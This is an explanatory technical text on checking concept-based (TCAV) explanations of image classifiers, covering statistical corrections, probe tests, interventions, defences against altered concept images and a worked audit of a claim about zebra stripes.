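If an analyst tests 100 concepts that the classifier doesn't use, each at the 5 per cent level, about five will appear significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4 per cent. Testing each concept at several layers increases the number of tests, so three concepts at nine layers require 27. Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, but they divide it only by two.

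For 100 tests, a full Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, but a real influence with a p-value of 0.001 now fails the test and becomes a false negative.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the concepts that pass. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

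p-value in position k ≤ k × q / m

Here m is the number of tests and q is the share of false positives that the analyst will accept. All concepts up to position k pass. With 100 concepts and q = 0.05, the concept in tenth place needs a p-value of at most 0.005, ten times the Bonferroni threshold. Without correction, if ten of the 100 concepts matter and all ten pass, the other 90 add 4.5 false positives on average, so almost a third of the list is wrong. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of dependent ones. TCAV tests often share the same random photographs, so the guarantee may hold only roughly for them.

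Teneggi and Sulam control errors differently in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), which tests whether a concept is important by betting. *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting* (2022) explains the general idea. The analyst starts with toy money and bets repeatedly against the hypothesis that the concept is unimportant. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the analyst does reach that amount, they can stop and reject the hypothesis at the 5 per cent level. With an ordinary t-test, checking after every run and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would produce far more false positives.

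Suppose the analyst bets 30 per cent of the money at even odds in each round. If the concept matters enough for the analyst to predict 75 per cent of outcomes correctly, the money will typically grow twentyfold in about 28 rounds. Testing an influential concept therefore takes less data than testing a marginal one.

The 2022 paper uses betting to test for conditional independence, meaning that a concept adds no information about the output once other information is known. In the example of the model that responds only to whether an animal is black or white, "cat" is associated with the output but adds nothing once the colour is known. A conditional test can correctly rule out "cat" if the analyst has included colour among the other concepts, but otherwise "cat" may still pass.

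An alternative to testing is to shrink uncertain scores towards zero, as U-ACE does. In a simplified case, Piratla and colleagues derive approximately

importance = (u · w) / (u · u + λσ²)

where w contains the weights that determine the output, u is the concept's average direction, σ² is the uncertainty about that direction, and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. If u and w are the same vector of length 1, the importance is 1 when there is no uncertainty, but only 0.25 when λσ² is 3. Shrinkage reduces false positives, but it can also make a concept look minor just because it is hard to recognise.

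None of these methods corrects a systematic error, whether the error comes from an attack or from ordinary data, as it did for the network that ignored the colour of bars.

### Probe accuracy on fresh concept images

If a probe can barely recognise a concept, neither a high nor a low score from its CAV means much. Kim and colleagues measured their probes' accuracy on held-out images, using a test set one third the size of the training set. In their main experiments, Nicolson and colleagues focused on CAVs with a test accuracy of at least 90 per cent. However, high accuracy is not evidence that the classifier uses the concept.

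Test images will expose an attack only if they come from a source that the attacker didn't reach. Suppose an attacker has moved the dotted images in the two-dimensional example to the position of the striped ones, (3, 1), while the random images remain at (1, 1). The CAV is then (2, 0). The probe separates the two sets perfectly, even when tested on altered dotted images that the analyst held back. Unaltered dotted images still lie at (1, 3), the same position along the CAV as the random images, so the probe can't tell them apart from the random ones.

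A weaker attack can pass this check. If the dotted images move only halfway, to (2, 2), the CAV is (1, 1). The dot product with the CAV is 2 for the random images and 4 for the altered dotted images, so the probe's threshold will be about 3. Unaltered dotted images also have a dot product of 4, so the probe accepts all of them, even though the attack has raised the sensitivity to "dotted" from 0 to 1. But striped images have the same dot product, so the probe misclassifies them as dotted. The fresh test set should therefore include images of other concepts as well as random photographs.

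### Stability across images and layers

An analyst can also repeat the whole analysis with different concept images, non-concept images or layers. If the result changes, it depends partly on those choices.

Disagreement between layers is hard to interpret because it can occur without either layer's score being a mistake. Nicolson and colleagues prove that two CAVs in different layers can have the same effect for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a possible periodic part. Real networks rarely meet this condition. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so lowering an activation by 2 before that step can change the result from 3 to 1 for one image but only from 1 to 0 for another. No single vector in the later layer reproduces both changes. In the melanoma classifier that Nicolson and colleagues examined, a ruler in the image seemed to count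 in favour of a malignant diagnosis at one layer and against it at another. The probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the ruler.

Agreement between scores can also mislead. In the same classifier, the scores for many clinical concepts agreed across layers, whether the non-concept images were random or showed skin without the feature. Irregular features scored high for malignancy, as a doctor would expect. Yet when the non-concept images showed skin without the feature, CAVs with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity to only one other, the CAV for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both CAVs used the same non-concept images. The pattern disappeared with random images,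 but the probes trained with those images were hardly better than guessing. The researchers rejected both sets of scores, although the scores were stable and medically plausible.

Comparing related CAVs exposed the problem, and it can also help against a targeted attack. In the halfway attack above, the cosine similarity between the dotted and striped CAVs rises from 0 to 0.71. The analyst will see this only if the attacker's target is among the concepts compared. Similar CAVs also occur even without an attack, when two concepts are entangled in ordinary data.

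Nicolson and colleagues also check which parts of the image a CAV depends on. They arrange its entries by image position and compute the length of the vector at each position. At early layers, the CAV for "dark corners" had its greatest lengths in the corners, which supports its label. The CAV for "dark borders" had its greatest lengths at the top, so it represented the other borders poorly. Randomly flipping the training images made the probe more accurate, but the CAV remained lopsided.

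Of these repetitions, only the one that replaces the altered images can expose an attack. The effect Brown and Kvinge measured persisted across sets of random photographs and usually across layers, but new concept images from an independent source should remove it. But a changed score would not prove tampering, because TCAV can also give different results for two sets of unaltered concept images.

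### Inspecting the CAV

Kim and colleagues proposed two ways to check visually whether a CAV matches its label. One uses DeepDream, a form of feature visualisation, to produce a picture of what the CAV represents. The picture for a knitted-texture CAV should look knitted.

Brown and Kvinge tested whether DeepDream would expose their untargeted attack. They altered images of stripes, honeycomb textures and scales by attacking layer mixed4d, then visualised the CAVs at mixed3b and mixed4b. The visualisations still resembled the original concepts, apart from strange colours, and the researchers concluded that DeepDream is not an effective defence.

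The experiment was small, and the attack did not target either of the visualised layers. The conclusion is still reasonable, because attacks on mixed4d greatly lowered the score for "striped" at both layers. The strange colours might warn an analyst who has a clean picture for comparison, which someone with only the altered images would lack. Brown and Kvinge did not visualise CAVs after a targeted attack. DeepDream might work better there, because an analyst would easily notice the error if "corgi" produced a picture of hexagonal cells.

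The other check is to sort photographs that the probe was not trained on by their similarity to the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, which showed that the CAV partly represented business clothes. Sorting a mixed collection with an attacked "corgi" CAV should put honeycombs near the top. This check looks more promising than DeepDream because it uses unaltered photographs, but Brown and Kvinge did not test it.

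### Whether the list of concepts is complete

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out an important concept. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score, which measures how much of a network's accuracy a list of concepts can account for:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

The analyst takes the dot product of each image's activations with every CAV on the list. A trained function reconstructs the activations from these numbers alone, and the rest of the network makes its prediction from the reconstruction. If the network is 90 per cent accurate, guessing is 10 per cent accurate and the prediction from the concepts alone is 50 per cent accurate, the completeness is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.5.

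A low completeness score means the network may rely on something missing from the list, such as a hospital's tag, but it doesn't show what that is. The score can also exaggerate how much is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of features is present. Listing every feature gives a completeness of 1, but leaving one out reduces it to 0, because the remaining features don't help predict the output.

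Completeness does not protect against false positives, because adding an irrelevant concept to a complete list does not lower the score. It is also a poor test for tampering, because an attack could raise the score. For example, a CAV labelled "corgi" that points towards honeycomb textures still supplies information that the network uses.

### Intervention

Intervening on a concept means changing only that concept and measuring the effect on the classifier's output. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues defined the causal concept effect as the average of these effects. For concepts with more than two values, such as an animal's colour, they compare the current value with the alternatives.

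Intervention comes closest to testing whether a classifier uses a concept, because if no intervention on the concept changes the output, the classifier doesn't use it. Intervention requires no CAV or concept images, so tampering with those images doesn't affect the test. If the result of an intervention conflicts with a TCAV score, the analyst has good reason to examine the images behind the CAV.

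An intervention can also reveal an influence that a slope misses. Suppose the probability of "zebra" follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 10s)), where s is the strength of the stripes from 0 to 1. For a photograph with full stripes, the probability is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.07, because the curve is almost flat there. A magnitude score based on this slope would make stripes look nearly irrelevant, yet removing them lowers the probability to 0.007, an effect of 0.99. The problem is smaller if the analyst uses the class score before it is converted to a probability.

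The main difficulty is changing the concept without changing anything else in the image. Painting over a zebra's stripes also removes edges and contrast, and the classifier may respond to those changes or to traces of the editing. Yeh and colleagues warn that altered images may no longer resemble the data the classifier was built for. Its response to them may be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs.

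An image generator can make an image with the stripes removed look more natural, but it may have learned to associate a lack of stripes with horses. If it changes the mane and ears along with the stripes, the measured effect covers all three, which could produce a false positive for stripes. The definition of the causal concept effect includes the image-generation process, so the same concept can have different effects on the same classifier under two generators.

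A control edit helps separate the effect of removing a concept from the effect of editing the image. The analyst changes the same area by a similar amount but leaves the concept recognisable, for example by tinting a zebra's coat while keeping its stripes visible. If removing the stripes lowers the class probability by 0.5 and tinting lowers it by 0.1, up to 0.1 of the first drop may come from the editing alone.

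Removing a concept can fail to reveal its influence if the classifier can rely on a substitute. If a network predicts "zebra" when it finds either stripes or an upright mane, its prediction will hardly change when the stripes are removed from a zebra with an upright mane. Adding stripes to a horse with a flat mane would reveal their influence. Averages can also hide an effect. If a change raises the probability by 0.3 for half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the causal concept effect is zero even though every prediction changes. Analysts should therefore test both adding and removing the concept, and look at the results for individual images.

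An analyst can easily change a predicted concept score in a CBM and observe the class, but this tests only the second stage, from concepts to class. To test the whole model, the analyst has to change the image itself.

Where realistic edits are impossible, a classifier's mistakes can provide some evidence about whether an explanation is right. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV gave one type of aneurysm a fairly high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate, which fits the unexpected score. But many other faults could cause the same mistakes, so this is much weaker evidence than an intervention.

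### Changing how the CAV is computed

*Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020) also tries to make the CAV itself more robust, using a technique borrowed from adversarial attacks. Before training the probe, the method slightly alters each concept image and each random example to raise the score of the class that the network predicts for it. This should move the two sets further apart. The method then trains several probes and averages their directions.

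They measured how many images from suitable classes a CAV could find, such as sharks for the concept "fins". In VGG16, the average over 50 runs rose from 18 to 77 per cent for "fins". For the "tail" CAV, which should find cats, the standard deviation between runs fell from 21 to 6 percentage points.

These large improvements in finding images don't show that the scores became more accurate. If the network already classifies the pictures of fins as sharks, the alteration makes them even more shark-like to it. The CAV may then point towards "shark" in general, which would help it find sharks but also give "fins" a misleadingly high score for the shark classes.

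Despite its name, the method has not been tested as a defence against altered concept images. Soni and colleagues evaluated it with an attack that altered the photographs being classified, and measured how close those photographs stayed to the CAV. If an attacker has tampered with the concept images, the method starts from the tampered versions.

He et al. tested their defence, GCAV, against the targeted token pushing attack. GCAV compresses the CAVs from all selected layers to the same length, trains a network to align them, and fuses them into a single vector. It then translates this vector back into each layer, where the analyst computes a sign score as usual. An attack on one layer should have less influence because the other layers also contribute to the fused vector.

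Pushing "dotted" towards "striped" raised the fused score of "dotted" for "zebra" from 0.38 to 0.49 at mixed5a, the attacked layer, and from 0.37 to 0.53 on average over the layers. The rise was a quarter as large as for ordinary TCAV at mixed5a, but more than half as large on average. At mixed5a, the attack only brought "dotted" up to about the neutral value, so it would not count as important there. On average, however, "dotted" overtook "zigzagged", which scores 0.50 without an attack, though it stayed behind "striped", at 0.70.

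This result covers only one concept, one class, one network and one attacked layer. He and colleagues do not report an untargeted attack, so it is unknown whether fusion would protect a concept that someone wants to hide. They also used the original attack without adapting it to their defence. An attacker who knew about the fusion could make the activations resemble stripes at several layers by minimising the sum of the distances across those layers instead of the distance at one. This may not be very difficult, since altered images often affect layers that the attack didn't target. The reported figures are therefore probably the best case for the defence.

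Agreement between layers is also a weaker check after fusion, because training penalises differences between the layers' scores. For "dotted" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, but the method was trained to produce that agreement, so it is not independent evidence. When He and colleagues removed the part of the training that preserves the original CAVs, the scores for "striped" collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer, which would make them stable but useless. Even with the full method, "zigzagged" scored slightly higher than "striped" for "zebra" in MobileNetV2, at 0.63 against 0.60.

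For CBMs, the comparable defence is adversarial training, which made attacks on X-rays and photographs much less successful but reduced accuracy on birds.

### Securing the origin of the images

Keeping the attacker away from the concept images is simpler. Brown and Kvinge call these images a single point of failure and argue that researchers should protect them as carefully as datasets and models.

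A laboratory can store a cryptographic hash of each concept and non-concept image, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. Comparing the codes before each analysis takes almost no effort and detects any later alteration. But the codes will still match if someone altered an image before the laboratory stored its hash, so the laboratory also needs to know who made the images, where they came from and who has handled them.

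Hashes also don't protect against a developer who supplies the images for an audit of their own classifier. The auditor should instead collect the images independently and keep them from the developer until the classifier can no longer be changed. The auditor should also choose the images, layers and random sets in advance, so that neither side can pick the ones that suit it best.

Kim and colleagues suggest recording the usual TCAV scores for each class, so that unusual scores can alert analysts to possible adversarial photographs. A similar record would help detect changes to the concept images. If the score for "striped" drops by half while the classifier and the zebra photographs stay the same, the analyst should compare the concept images with an earlier copy.

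### The checks compared

The table assumes that an attacker has altered the concept images but not the classifier.

| Check | False positives it can catch | False negatives it can catch | Altered concept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance against random CAVs | Those from a chance choice of random images | None | Not detected |
| Correction for many tests | Chance results in a long list | None, and it may add some | Not detected |
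| Probe accuracy on fresh images | Those from a CAV that doesn't match its label | Those from a poor CAV | Often detected, but a partial attack can pass |
| Repeating the analysis with new concept images | Those specific to the first set | Those specific to the first set | Likely detected if the source is independent |
| Other layers and non-concept images | Some | Some | Usually not detected |
| Comparing related CAVs | Those from entangled concepts | Few | A targeted attack may be detected |
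| DeepDream | Those from a clearly wrong CAV | Few | Missed in the one published test |
| Completeness | None | Concepts missing from the list | Not reliably detected |
| Intervention | Most, if the edit changes only the concept | Most, if the analyst both adds and removes it | No effect on the result, so a conflict with TCAV can expose them |
| Hashes and records of origin | None directly | None directly | Detected if the alteration came after the record |

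### A worked check: "stripes do not matter for zebra"

Suppose a developer reports that stripes do not matter to a classifier's "zebra" class. The evidence is a sign score of 0.51 at one layer, with a p-value of 0.4. The developer has supplied the 40 striped images used to compute the CAV. All figures in this example are invented.

The p-value alone doesn't support the claim, so the auditor asks for a confidence interval and a positive control. The interval runs from 0.44 to 0.58, and the same procedure correctly finds that "red" matters to "fire engine". The method can therefore detect a strong influence, and the interval is narrow enough to rule one out along this CAV. The auditor still doesn't know whether the CAV represents stripes.

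The auditor photographs 50 striped objects and collects 50 photographs without stripes, some showing dots and checks. The developer's probe is 95 per cent accurate on held-out images from the supplied folder but 56 per cent on the new ones. Someone may have altered the folder, or it may contain an unusual kind of stripe. Either way, the score of 0.51 is not good evidence about stripes in general.

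A new CAV, trained on half of the new striped images, recognises the other half well. With 30 different sets of random photographs, its average sign score is about 0.9 at each of three layers. This is evidence against the developer's claim but doesn't disprove it, because the new CAV may point towards black-and-white contrast instead of stripes.

The auditor then removes the stripes from 100 zebras in the photographs, keeping their outlines, manes and patches of black and white, and the average probability of "zebra" falls from 0.92 to 0.41. It falls only to 0.86 after a control edit that tints the coat but leaves the stripes visible. Adding stripes to horses raises it from 0.02 to 0.35, while adding dots raises it only to 0.05. Editing alone can't plausibly explain these differences, so the classifier does use stripes, and the developer's explanation is a false negative interpretation.

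If adding or removing stripes had changed the output no more than the control edits did, both on average and for individual images, the auditor would have had good evidence for the developer's claim. The auditor would still have had reason to reject the developer's CAV because of its low accuracy on new images.
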